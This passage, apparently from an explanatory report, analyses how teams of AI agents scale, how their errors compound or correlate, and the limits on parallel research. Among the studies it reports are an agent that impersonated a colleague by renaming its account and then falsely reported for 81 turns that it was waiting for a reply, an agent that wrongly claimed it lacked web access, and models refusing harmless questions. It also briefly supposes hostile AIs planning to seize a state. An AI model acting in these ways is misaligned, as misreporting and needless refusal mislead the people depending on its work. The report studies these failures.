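Some of those customers had modelled their agent teams on their organisation charts, with one subagent for invoices, another for shipping and a third for returns. Different departments built overlapping subagents and added contradictory rules to shared prompts. Each department tested its own part, but nobody measured whether the whole system worked. Anthropic does not name the customers. Because these teams were performing badly, the cases don't show how often a well-designed team would do worse than a single agent.

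Researchers have found similar problems in programming. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* describes an experiment in which two agents sharing a coding job did worse than one agent doing all the work. Diyi Yang, its senior author, said the best coding agents lost nearly half their capability when they worked in pairs.

### The case for subagents

Anthropic still recommends subagents for work that can run in parallel or benefits from a separate context. Each subagent can also have its own permissions. A research subagent might be able to read files but not change them, which limits the damage it can do by mistake.

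Neubig also accepts that some jobs need more than one agent. If two agents negotiate for different people, they shouldn't share everything they know. The same applies when one agent has access to information that the others must not see.

Epoch AI expects teams of agents to become more common because agents are taking on longer tasks. Waiting for one agent may be acceptable when a task takes ten minutes, but it is much less acceptable when the task takes a month. Epoch AI also expects that running many separate copies won't be enough, because the agents will often have to coordinate and share what they learn.

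These recommendations conflict less than they seem to, because tasks differ in how much information their parts share. Subagents handling invoices, shipping and returns may all need the details of the same order, while subagents researching road deaths in five countries need different facts. For a short job, or one where each step depends on the last, the experiments support starting with a single agent. A team makes more sense when the parts are separate and each is long enough to justify the effort of explaining it to a subagent.

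### Newer models and much larger teams

Results from older experiments may not hold for newer models, and the benefit of adding agents could be larger or smaller. A better model can do more alone, which leaves less for a team to add, but it may also be better at dividing work and sharing information. In Anthropic's voting experiment, for example, groups running Mythos 5 did far better than groups running other models.

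Kim and colleagues checked their findings on three newer models, using the web research test. With GPT-5.2, a single agent got 45 percent right and the best teams got 48 percent. Moving from a single agent to a team raised Gemini 3.0 Pro's score from 36 to 50 percent and Gemini 3.0 Flash's from 34 to 48 percent. GPT-5.2, the strongest single agent, gained the least, as the researchers expected, but both Gemini models gained much more than the older models had on average. The researchers' formula predicted that hybrid teams would do best with each of the three models, but it was wrong for all of them.

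The software around a model can become outdated too. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) points out that developers build in assumptions about what a model can't do alone, and that these stop being true as models improve. A fixed division into planner, programmer and checker might help a weak model but hinder a stronger one. Most of the models in these experiments were well behind the best of late 2026, and the 128-agent tests used a model with only about 9 billion parameters. The largest ScaleMAS team running Claude Sonnet 5 had eight agents.

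Even 128 agents is a small team compared with the 1,000 that formalized Fermat's Last Theorem or the roughly 10,000 that worked on Navier–Stokes. The smaller teams also had much smaller tasks. A financial question may split into only three useful parts, so a hundredth agent would have nothing to do. The first Fermat proof had about 29,500 intermediate theorems, enough to occupy a far larger team.

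If Kim and colleagues' formula for the number of turns held for 1,000 agents, they would take about 400,000 turns, or 400 each. That would be far too many for a question one agent can answer in seven turns, but it might be reasonable for a project that lasts several days. The formula is based on teams of a few agents, so the real number could be higher or lower.

A direct test would give the same large project to teams of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 agents, each with the same model and the same total number of tokens. The output tokens alone for four runs the size of the second Fermat project would cost about $320,000 at public prices.

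## Do errors compound or cancel across many instances?

Errors compound when a job needs every instance to get its part right. They do much less harm when one success is enough and someone can tell which instance succeeded.

Suppose 100 instances each do one part of a job, each part is right 99 percent of the time, and a single wrong part ruins the result. The chance that all 100 are right is 0.99^100, or 37 percent. If a check catches and repairs nine errors in ten, only one part in 1,000 stays wrong, and the job succeeds about 90 percent of the time.

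Now suppose the 100 instances are all looking for the same flaw in a program, and each has a 1 percent chance of finding it. The chance that they all miss it is again 37 percent, so at least one finds it 63 percent of the time. With 300 instances, that rises to 95 percent, whereas a job with 300 parts that must all be right would succeed only 5 percent of the time.

Errors also do less damage if a team can check its work part by part. Suppose a job has 1,000 parts, again with a 1 percent error rate. A team that can test only the finished result has to do the whole job about 23,000 times, on average, before every part is right in the same attempt. A team that can test each part redoes about ten parts. Without checks, the first team that proved Fermat's Last Theorem would have needed an error rate below about one in 43,000 for an even chance of getting all of its 29,500 or so intermediate theorems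 right.

These calculations assume that errors are independent, meaning that one instance's mistake doesn't change the chance of another's. This is often untrue for copies of the same model.

### Why long tasks fail more often

An agent working alone also has to get many steps right in a row. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposes a simple model in which an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task. The minutes are those a person would need for the task, whatever time the agent takes. Statisticians call the chance of failing at the next moment the hazard, so this is a constant-hazard model:

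chance of success = 0.5^(t ÷ h)

Here t is the length of the task and h is the agent's half-life, the task length at which it succeeds 50 percent of the time. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50 percent chance of completing one day's work has a 25 percent chance of completing two days' work.

The model implies that very reliable work is possible only on much shorter tasks. The table shows this for an agent with a half-life of 24 hours.

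| Chance of success required | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50 percent | 24 hours |
| 80 percent | 7.7 hours |
| 90 percent | 3.6 hours |
| 99 percent | 21 minutes |
| 99.9 percent | 2 minutes |

Ord found that this curve matched METR's early 2025 test results about as well as METR's own curve, which has an extra adjustable number. Ord's curve predicts that tasks an agent completes 80 percent of the time are about a third as long as those it completes half the time, but METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found they were a quarter to a sixth as long.

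People did better on long tasks than a constant hazard rate would predict. They completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. At a constant hazard rate, they would have completed 6 percent of 12-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20 percent. Ord suggests that people may be better at recovering from mistakes. The data also mixed people of different abilities, which could produce the same pattern.

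Ord has since changed his mind. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, quotes Ord's 2026 conclusion that agents' hazard rates probably fall as a task goes on. Zhao argues that METR's curves can't establish this, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same shape.

For example, suppose an agent has a 90 percent chance of getting through each hour of an easy task and a 10 percent chance for each hour of a hard one. If half the tasks are easy, it completes 50 percent of one-hour tasks. It completes 41 percent of two-hour tasks (the average of 81 and 1), compared with the 25 percent expected if all tasks had the same constant hourly failure rate. The agent seems to become more reliable with time, although its failure rate never changes within any task.

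Running the same task several times can help separate these explanations. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which 83 percent of the sets of repeated runs either all succeeded or all failed. If the runs were independent, about 60 percent of the sets would have done so. A second attempt by the same model therefore tends to repeat the first result. Zhao's own analysis of repeated runs found no evidence that hazards decline over the course of a task, though it depends on several assumptions that the data cannot confirm.

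One of those assumptions is that the first hour of a long task is as hard as a task that lasts only an hour. Zhao tested this with chains of small calculations, each using the previous result. Qwen3-8B, a small model, got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task had 24 steps. When the same steps were the first half of a 48-step task, it got them right in 573. A second small model, gpt-oss-20b, also did worse on these steps when the task was longer. Most of Qwen3-8B's drop seems to come from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt.

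Zhao also gave Qwen3-8B the correct result of step 24 and asked for the remaining steps as a new task. Its error rate fell back to that of a short task. If this holds for real projects, dividing a long job among fresh instances could reduce errors, provided someone has verified the result each one starts from.

### When one agent's mistake becomes another's premise

An agent that receives a wrong result usually has no sign that it is wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Its false belief that it had asked Alex did more damage than any later step.

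Wang and colleagues traced each of 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems to the first error that led to its failure. Half of these errors occurred in the first 18 percent of the run. In 72 percent of the runs, the agents' records contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88 percent of those cases no agent acted on it. Something flagged a problem in 31 percent of the runs, but no response removed the error.

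All 95 runs had failed, so they don't show how often agents catch their mistakes in time. The runs also come from older public collections, and a Claude model did the tracing. People had separately labelled the decisive mistake in 88 of the runs, and in 37 of those the model found an earlier origin than they had.

The best-known classification of such failures is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, published in 2025. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), MAST sorts failures in 1,642 records of agents' work from seven systems into 14 types, in three groups: problems in system design, such as unclear roles; agents working at cross purposes; and missing or faulty checks. A language model labelled the full collection, and three people labelled each record in a much smaller set.

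MAST's failure rates describe older models in systems such as MetaGPT and ChatDev, so they are a poor guide to how often current teams fail. The types of failure in MAST still occur, however. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), which studies agents that can consult a stronger model, applied MAST to its own failed runs. The most common failures were ignoring another agent's input and checking work incorrectly. The mix of failures depended on the set-up, because agents can ignore advice only in set-ups where they receive it.

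*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) is the closest large study of newer models. It covers more than 2,500 runs with models including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. Its results are not directly comparable with MAST's because the agents worked for different people or organisations and could not see each other's files.

Shekkizhar and colleagues found no case in which an agent checked another agent's factual claim against a source. Agents sometimes repeated a calculation, but they took statements about files and websites on trust. In one example, an agent wrongly reported that it had no web access, although it could have fetched pages with a short program. The other agents accepted this and did not try again. In another, a lead agent wrote that an expert's report had not been provided, when an agent it had never contacted had it.

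Both ways of passing on errors appeared in Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's forecasting experiment. On one question, the later stages of a three-stage sequence gave a confident forecast without checking whether the first stage had found any real evidence. On another, one agent in a debate gave up the better view after the others criticized it.

Mistakes don't always multiply as they pass between agents. In the scaling study, teams whose agents communicated failed, on average, about as often as single agents.

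### Why copies make the same mistakes

If one instance is right 90 percent of the time, a majority vote among three independent instances is right 97 percent of the time, and a vote among nine is right 99.9 percent of the time. But copies of a model are not independent, because they have the same weights and learned from the same text.

Suppose half of the model's errors come from blind spots, questions that every copy gets wrong in the same way, and the other half are random. The table shows how this affects the vote.

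| Number of copies voting | All errors independent | Half the errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 percent | 90 percent |
| 3 | 97.2 percent | 94.2 percent |
| 9 | 99.9 percent | 95.0 percent |
| Any larger number | Approaches 100 percent | Never exceeds 95 percent |

Voting corrects random errors but not errors that most copies share. It can also give worse results than a single copy. If each copy has a 40 percent chance of being right on a hard question and the wrong copies all give the same answer, a vote among 101 copies is right only about 2 percent of the time.

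Review by a copy has the same weakness. Suppose a reviewer normally catches nine errors in ten, but half of the errors come from blind spots it shares with the writer. It misses all of those and a tenth of the rest, which is 55 errors in 100 instead of 10. The job with 100 parts, which succeeded 90 percent of the time with an independent reviewer, succeeds 58 percent of the time with this one.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measured how consistently leading models answer 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture aren't steaming. The questions come in groups of four similar ones, and each model answered every question six times. The table compares average results for the five most consistent models with the results expected from their single-try accuracy if every answer were independent.

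| What the model had to do | If independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Answer correctly on one try | 96.9 percent | 96.9 percent |
| Get at least one of four tries right | Over 99.99 percent | 97.8 percent |
| Get all four tries right | 88 percent | 95.5 percent |
| Get four tries right on each of four similar questions | 60 percent | 85.8 percent |

The models repeated their mistakes, which made their answers more consistent than independent answers would have been but meant that extra tries hardly helped. Across all 18 models tested, questions that a model got wrong all six times accounted for about half of the shortfall in the strictest measure.

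Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on one try, but 29.4 points behind when all 16 answers had to be right. Some of Opus 5.5's failures were refusals to answer harmless questions.

Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed, so these error rates are not typical of easy questions. About three quarters of the wrong answers were mistakes in reading images. A model that failed one question was only slightly more likely to fail the other three in its group, which shows that a blind spot can be narrow. Asking a copy to answer a reworded version of a question may therefore catch more errors than repeating the original, though the study did not test this.

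### How much different models help

Different models also share many mistakes. In one group of four similar spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, while the other three questions caused few errors.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, while random picks would have matched 33 percent of the time. On another set, with more options, they agreed 42 percent of the time, against 13 percent for random picks. Two Meta models, one apparently built from the other, agreed 97 percent of the time.

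Models from the same company, or with the same underlying design, agreed more often. On the second set, each similarity added about seven percentage points. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. Choosing a reviewer from another company should therefore help, but less than one might expect from a model developed independently.

A standard formula from survey statistics gives a rough measure of how much a panel loses in this way. If k voters have errors with an average correlation of φ, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, then:

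effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) studied how nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another. The models' average correlation was 0.391, so together they were equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes. At the same correlation, even a million models would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6.

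The panel of nine models was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for its best member. Independent voters with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 94 percent. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9 percent of the time, so agreement was much weaker evidence than it looked. Most of these models date from 2024 or 2025, and people also disagree about many of the sentences.

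A newer test gave a similar result. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that missed a question chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 percent, but the vote often failed to pick that answer.

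Even a perfect method of choosing among models' answers cannot help when none of the answers is right. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) studied 67 leading models and found questions in mathematics, programming and science that every model got wrong when the models had to write their own answers. On multiple-choice questions, at least one model chose correctly almost every time. The share of questions that all the models failed was 2.5 to 8.3 times what the correlations between pairs of models would suggest.

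### What catches the errors

The most useful checks don't depend on the model's judgment. The proof checker Lean, for example, rejects an invalid proof even if every copy of the model judges it valid. A program's tests work the same way for the cases they cover. When every part of a task must be right, either kind of check lets agents retry each part until it passes, so one successful attempt per part is enough.

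Such a check covers only what someone has written down, which is why Lean missed the wrong definitions in the textbook project. *The Ineliminable Anchor* points out that checking each part also can't replace checking the whole, because parts that work separately can fail together. A team may therefore need both quick checks during the work and a slower test of the finished result.

Without such a program, an agent can still compare a claim with its source. Wang and colleagues judged that three measures would have addressed most of the failures they traced: a separate reviewer that reads the evidence the agents ignored, a fixed statement of what the task requires, and repeated checks of the agents' beliefs against the actual files or websites. They did not rerun the systems with these measures to test that judgment.

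Returning an agent to an earlier point would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the error was in a plan or rule that the agent would have followed again.

A fresh reviewer has no commitment to the writer's plan and hasn't read the reasoning that led to the mistake. That helps with slips and misunderstandings, but a copy of the writer has the same blind spots. Using a different model removes some of them, though a weaker reviewer may reject correct answers it can't work out itself. When Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model's answers to grade others, the grades were too high for less accurate models, especially those from the same company, and too low for more accurate ones.

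False alarms limit how much review is worth doing. If one part in 100 is wrong, a reviewer that catches 90 percent of errors and rejects 5 percent of good parts raises more than five false alarms for every error it finds. Each false alarm takes time to investigate, and an agent may damage a good part while trying to repair it.

Reviewers also have trouble detecting missing evidence. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that a stronger checker cannot recover evidence that no earlier agent retrieved. If five subagents all overlook the same important study, a reviewer that reads only their reports will not notice the omission. To find the study, it would have to repeat part of the search, which takes much more work than reading the reports.

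Some work is hard to check. It can take years to learn whether a forecast was right, and a company that follows one strategy never learns how another would have turned out. More copies can produce more arguments for each option, but their agreement adds little evidence if they all make the same mistake.

Shared errors can also do harm when the instances work for unrelated customers. Kim, Garg and colleagues simulated employers that used language models to rank applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 employers ranked at random, only 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20 percent got none. Some of those people were probably poor candidates, but an employer can't easily find out which, because it never sees how well the people it rejects would have done the job.

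## How far can more instances shorten a project?

More instances make a project faster only until they are all waiting for the same step. In the example of road deaths in five countries, one agent needed 53 minutes, including three for planning and comparing. Even if any number of subagents could share the other 50 minutes of work, the team would still need those three minutes, so it could be at most about 18 times as fast as the single agent.

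### Amdahl's law and serial depth

The computer designer Gene Amdahl made this argument in 1967 about machines with many processors. Suppose a share s of the work must happen in sequence, and n instances divide the rest evenly. The formula now called Amdahl's law gives the result:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ n)

If 5 percent of the work is sequential, ten instances are 6.9 times as fast as one, and a thousand are 19.6 times as fast. Even a million are less than 20 times as fast, because the sequential twentieth of the work takes as long as it did with one instance.

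In most projects, sequential and parallel work are mixed together, because each step depends on some earlier steps but not others. The longest chain of dependent steps is the project's serial depth. If a project has 1,000 one-hour steps and its longest chain has 50, it takes at least 50 hours. The speedup is again limited to 20 times, but other instances can do the remaining 950 steps while the chain is under way. Twenty or thirty well-organised instances might get close to that limit, while a thousand would spend most of their time waiting.

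Both calculations assume that dividing the work takes no extra time. Real teams spend time on briefings, messages and merging their results, and some do worse beyond a certain size. NTT Research's *Can Adding More AI Agents Reduce Performance?* describes a study in which accuracy peaked at 16 agents and then fell.

Instances can sometimes shorten the chain by starting a step before the previous one is finished. The agents that formalized Fermat's Last Theorem could prove a theorem while the statements it relied on were still unproved, which helps explain why so many could work at once. On Navier–Stokes, some groups tried to prove one answer while others tried to prove the opposite. But guessing further ahead soon requires far more instances. If every step has ten possible results, preparing for all of them takes 1,000 instances for three steps ahead and 10 billion for ten.

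### Faster instances

A faster instance shortens every step it performs, including the sequential ones. AI 2027's example hardware could run either 440,000 slow copies or 1,000 copies that are 30 times as fast. On a job that is 5 percent sequential, the slow copies would finish almost 20 times as fast as a single slow copy. The fast copies would finish about 590 times as fast as that single copy, although together they write only a fifteenth as much text per second as the slow copies. The slow copies would finish first only if less than about 1/30,000 of the job were sequential.

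A faster model doesn't shorten the time an agent spends waiting for something else. If an agent spends half its time waiting for tests to run, making the model 30 times as fast makes the agent only 1.9 times as fast.

### Experiments, chips and people

Much of the waiting in AI research is for experiments to finish. A training run is a long series of computations, each of which needs the result of the one before. Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that more chips let researchers run more experiments at once, but only better technology, such as faster chips, shortens each experiment.

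The experiments also compete for chips with the instances that design them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) calls computing power a "gating factor" that may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink. In August 2026, new security restrictions on OpenAI's Astra models cut the chips allocated to reinforcement learning with those models by 59.2 percent in one week. Work on other models took up about 85 percent of the freed capacity, which suggests that computing power was already scarce.

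People are another bottleneck. At OpenAI, they still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up a model or release it. They also intervened at least once in over half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. If a task that would take a person six hours needs 15 minutes of a researcher's attention, one researcher can direct at most 32 such tasks in an eight-hour day, however many agents are available. Those tasks would take a person 24 working days.

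In *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, Davenport (2026) argues that people can keep track of perhaps fewer than ten agents, and wants governments to outlaw large swarms for that reason. The second Fermat team shows that 1,000 agents can do useful work without a researcher directing them, but Lean checked every proof, and few other jobs have a check that good.

Adding instances doesn't necessarily speed up work in the physical world. According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 475*, researchers at Google DeepMind expect physical resources and testing to limit AI scientists more than a shortage of promising ideas will. They propose a market to match ideas with scarce laboratory capacity. Current models also have difficulty using laboratory equipment. Clark reports that the best model passed 45.3 percent on SciUniverse, a set of 92 tasks in a mostly automated laboratory.

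### What fits into a few hours

Enough instances can finish a job in a few hours if it consists of many short pieces that don't depend on one another's results. A million pieces of 20 minutes each would take one instance 38 years. Ten thousand instances would take about 33 hours, and a million would take 20 minutes.

Useful jobs of this kind include translating a library, checking the references in every article a journal has published, and searching thousands of programs for security flaws. Harmful ones include sending personal fraud messages to a million people and flooding a public consultation with invented comments. Doing everything at once helps criminals more than translators, because banks and police normally learn about a new fraud from its first victims and then warn everyone else. If all the messages arrive within 20 minutes, the warning comes too late.

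Other jobs are only partly divisible. Many instances can look for a way into a company's network at the same time, but the next steps depend on what they find inside. Those steps may still take only hours, since they happen on computers. Defenders can also search for flaws and write fixes in parallel, but the owner of each system has to test and install the fix, which can take weeks.

Clinical trials, construction and most politics can't be done in hours. A million instances could compare candidate drugs overnight, but patients would still have to take the chosen one for months. Seizing control of a state probably can't be done in hours either, because it depends on how soldiers, officials and the public react to each move. A hostile group of AIs could do much of the planning quickly, but it would still have to wait for those reactions.

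Epoch AI believes that most economically relevant tasks can be divided into parts that need little shared context, though it calls the exact share an open problem. Even if that is right, a divided task may still take a long time because one of its parts does.

### A ceiling on useful research effort

Phil Trammell, Epoch AI's head of economics, argues that a field can use only so much research effort at any moment. Unlike a second factory, which doubles the output of goods, a second copy of the same discovery is worth almost nothing. Extra researchers therefore help only if someone can divide the research into different useful parts and combine the results.

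In standard models of economic growth, every doubling of research effort speeds up progress by the same proportion. The models allow for some duplicated work, but they set no limit on the speedup. If the proportion were 40 percent, a billion times as many researchers would make progress about 24,000 times as fast. Trammell finds this implausible and gives the example of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes with today's tools, because they would have to find improvements, make them and test them, probably several times over.

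He therefore adds "parallelization technology" to the model, meaning whatever lets people or AIs divide, coordinate and combine research. It could be software for running a team of agents, or a simulator accurate enough to test many changes to a factory at once. The scarcer of the two, researchers or parallelization technology, then limits effective research effort. In the past researchers were usually scarcer, so the ceiling had little effect on the data economists use. Automated research could change that within a few years.

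Whether AI that improves itself causes an explosion in capabilities then depends partly on how fast the ceiling rises, and Trammell describes three cases:

| How fast parallelization technology improves | Result of automating research |
|---|---|
| At least as fast as research effort grows | The explosion that standard models predict |
| More slowly than research effort, but faster than technology in general | An explosion that takes longer |
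| Only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth | Perhaps faster growth, but no indefinite acceleration |

Trammell still thinks automated research will probably cause a technological explosion, but he criticizes forecasters for estimating when it will happen without measuring one of the quantities the timing depends on.

Trammell also argues that copies of an AI may be easier to coordinate than people. New instances can start with the same weights and context, exchange code and experiment records without years of education, and presumably won't leave to start a rival company. He expects the change from human to AI researchers to raise the ceiling a lot, but only once. Raising it further would require continued improvements in the technology.

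*We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* makes the stronger claim that, with identical weights, developers can apply any extra training to all copies and every copy can understand what another writes. A commenter objected that a developer probably can't merge a million copies that have each been trained on something different. The commenter also said they sometimes couldn't understand in the morning the code they had written the night before.

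Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr, because copies share their biases. He calls this a severe limitation of current models, but expects that developers will eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human ones. Combining ideas is also difficult. Azhar and Warren (2026) tested blending several models' answers and report in *Why one AI is better than four* that only about a quarter of one model's good ideas survived.

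Parallelization technology seems to be improving quickly. Cursor's redesign, for example, removed nearly all the conflicts between agents without changing the models. Mollick had expected that people would need to carefully design how agent teams are organised, much as they build a company, but in *The Dot and the Swarm* (2026) he says he was wrong because AI can learn to organise work itself. These examples don't give a rate of improvement, though, so they don't show which of Trammell's cases is right.

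### Naam's case that agents add speed

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction author, is more sceptical in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026). He argues that running more agents in parallel solves many problems faster but does much less to improve the ability to solve harder problems. On hard problems, he finds that the gains often shrink very quickly as the team grows and may stop altogether.

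Naam compares the gains from adding agents that experiments have measured with those assumed in studies that predict an intelligence explosion. He plots both for up to 100 agents, then extends the curves to a billion. He scales each curve so that its gain from one agent to ten equals one unit. At a billion agents, the assumed gains are orders of magnitude larger than those extrapolated from the experiments.

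Such a gap can arise because two curves that look similar for small teams can give very different answers for a billion agents. Suppose going from one agent to ten adds one unit of effective effort. If every further tenfold increase also adds one unit, a billion agents gain nine units. If every tenfold increase instead multiplies the team's effective effort by five, they gain about 490,000. The largest controlled tests used 128 agents, so any estimate for a billion depends almost entirely on the curve someone chooses. Naam says he has less experimental data than he would like and expects to revise his estimates.

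His argument also rests on an earlier post, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), in which he estimated that the feedback from better AI to faster AI research would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Some of his evidence comes from OpenAI, where token use per researcher grew 124-fold while experiments per researcher grew only 1.6-fold. At that rate, ten times as many tokens would produce only 25 percent more experiments.

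### What OpenAI's data show

The two numbers presumably come from the charts in OpenAI's September report, since its text describes the same trends but includes neither number. At the start of 2026, the median member of OpenAI's research organisation used coding agents only modestly. By mid-August, the median member was using more than $600 of tokens a day at public prices, and the top tenth were using more than $7,000. Tunguz (2026), in *Is the 3x AI Productivity Gain just a Computer that Never Sleeps?*, puts the median at $14 a day in late March, so it rose about 40-fold in under five months. In August, the number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025.

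The 124-fold increase is so large partly because the agents ran very little at first. Before June, OpenAI's agents ran for fewer hours in total than its researchers worked. By mid-August, they were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Even if an agent's hour were worth as much as a person's, total labour would have grown only about fourfold. If experiments grew 1.6-fold over the same period, then at that rate ten times as much labour would produce a little over twice as many experiments, which is still a poor return but much better than a 25 percent increase.

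Tunguz points out that 3.1 workdays is roughly what one machine provides by running day and night while its supervisor works eight hours. Most of this use is therefore probably many researchers each running a few agents, so it is weak evidence of what happens when a thousand agents share one project.

The number of experiments can overstate or understate how much agents speed up research. OpenAI notes that its supply of chips also grew, so agents may have caused only part of the increase. But agents also find bugs and watch over training runs, which can make each experiment more useful without increasing the number. OpenAI believes that agents are speeding up its research meaningfully, but expects overall progress to grow more slowly than these counts. Its data support Naam's point that tokens are a very poor measure of research, but they don't show how strong the feedback is.

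### The case for a large multiplier

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, expects a much larger effect. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that the number of AIs of a given ability that could run at once was growing about 25-fold a year, with a factor of 2.5 from more chips and 10 from more efficient models. Human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year. If AIs come to do as much research as people and these trends continue, total research effort will suddenly grow hundreds of times faster than it does now. Forethought expects this to produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years.

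The argument doesn't require all the extra computing power to go into more copies. A developer could run fewer, more capable models or let each AI think for longer. In some fields, exceptional human researchers are hundreds of times more productive than their colleagues, so better AIs might help more than additional ones. Using fewer AIs would also avoid much of the coordination that worries Trammell.

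Forethought expects the fastest progress in fields that depend on reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics, computer science and computational biology. It expects drug development and high-energy physics to speed up less because their experiments are slow or expensive.

Diminishing returns weaken this argument less than one might expect. Economists often describe them with an exponent, λ, which measures how much researchers "step on each other's toes":

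effective effort = (number of researchers)^λ

If λ is 1, ten researchers achieve ten times as much as one. Clark quotes Toby Ord's analysis "Swarm Scaling", which finds that ten times as many agents are worth only 3 to 5 times as much, so λ is between about 0.5 and 0.7. In one comparison, a team of four agents needed about twice as many tokens as a single agent to do equally well. Each member used about half as many tokens as the single agent, so the team could in theory finish in about half the time.

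The table compares Ord's range with Amdahl's law for a job that is 5 percent sequential.

| Instances | Amdahl's law | Ord's low value | Ord's high value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 3 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 27 | 125 |
| 1 million | Just under 20 | 729 | 15,625 |

With Ord's values, multiplying the number of AI researchers by 25 each year would multiply research effort by 4.6 to 9.5 each year, which is still much faster than 5 percent growth. Ord had hoped to find a lower λ, which would have made an intelligence explosion less likely. But a power law has no ceiling, and measurements on small teams can't show whether real projects have one. If Trammell is right, the last row of the table could be far too high for today's technology.

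Ord's comparison may also overstate how well single agents do. In a separate comment, Ord accepts that a single agent probably gains less from extra tokens once its context is full and needs compaction, so a team's disadvantage might be smaller on a job of many millions of tokens.

### How the large teams fit

The second Fermat run is strong evidence that some difficult projects can use a thousand agents. The team wrote about 550 times as fast as one agent writing 35 tokens a second. If a single agent would have needed the same number of tokens, Amdahl's law implies that less than 0.1 percent of the work was sequential. If a single agent would have needed only a tenth as many, because it had no colleagues to coordinate with, the team was about 55 times as fast, which is within Ord's range for 1,000 agents. In that case, up to 1.7 percent of the work was sequential.

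However, formalizing a known proof is an unusually favourable case. Anthropic gave the team 59 milestones, which meant that much of the planning other steps depended on was already done. Researchers trying to improve an AI model usually don't know in advance which intermediate results they will need.

Navier–Stokes is a better test of Naam's claim, because nobody knew the answer. One agent running the same model might eventually have found the proof, but it would have needed more than a century to write as much as the 10,000 agents did. Nobody would have waited that long, so even if the team added only speed, that speed was in practice necessary to solve the problem.

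*Artificial symbiotic intelligence* (Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika, 2026) suggests that artificial general intelligence may arrive as a society of agents that can do more together than any one model. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work doesn't establish that, because OpenAI never tested how a smaller team would have done with the same budget. Naam's distinction would still matter for a problem that needs an idea no copy of the model is likely to have. Something like this has already happened in small teams, where the ScaleMAS teams' algebra scores improved little beyond 16 agents.

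### How to test the disagreement

Naam treats data newly released by Anthropic as a natural experiment, and has published predictions about it so that readers can check them. Trammell proposes a controlled experiment. Researchers would give larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as training NanoGPT, a small language model, more efficiently. They would measure each group's progress over a fixed period and look for the size at which extra agents mostly duplicate work or interfere with one another. Then they would repeat the test with better coordination software to see how much that size changes.

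Such a test has to distinguish progress lost to working in parallel from progress lost because improvements get harder to find as a project goes on. One way would be to compare 100 agents working for one day with ten agents working for ten days, with the same total chip time for each group's training runs. Both groups would put 100 agent-days into the same problem, so if the larger group made less progress, the likely cause would be working in parallel.
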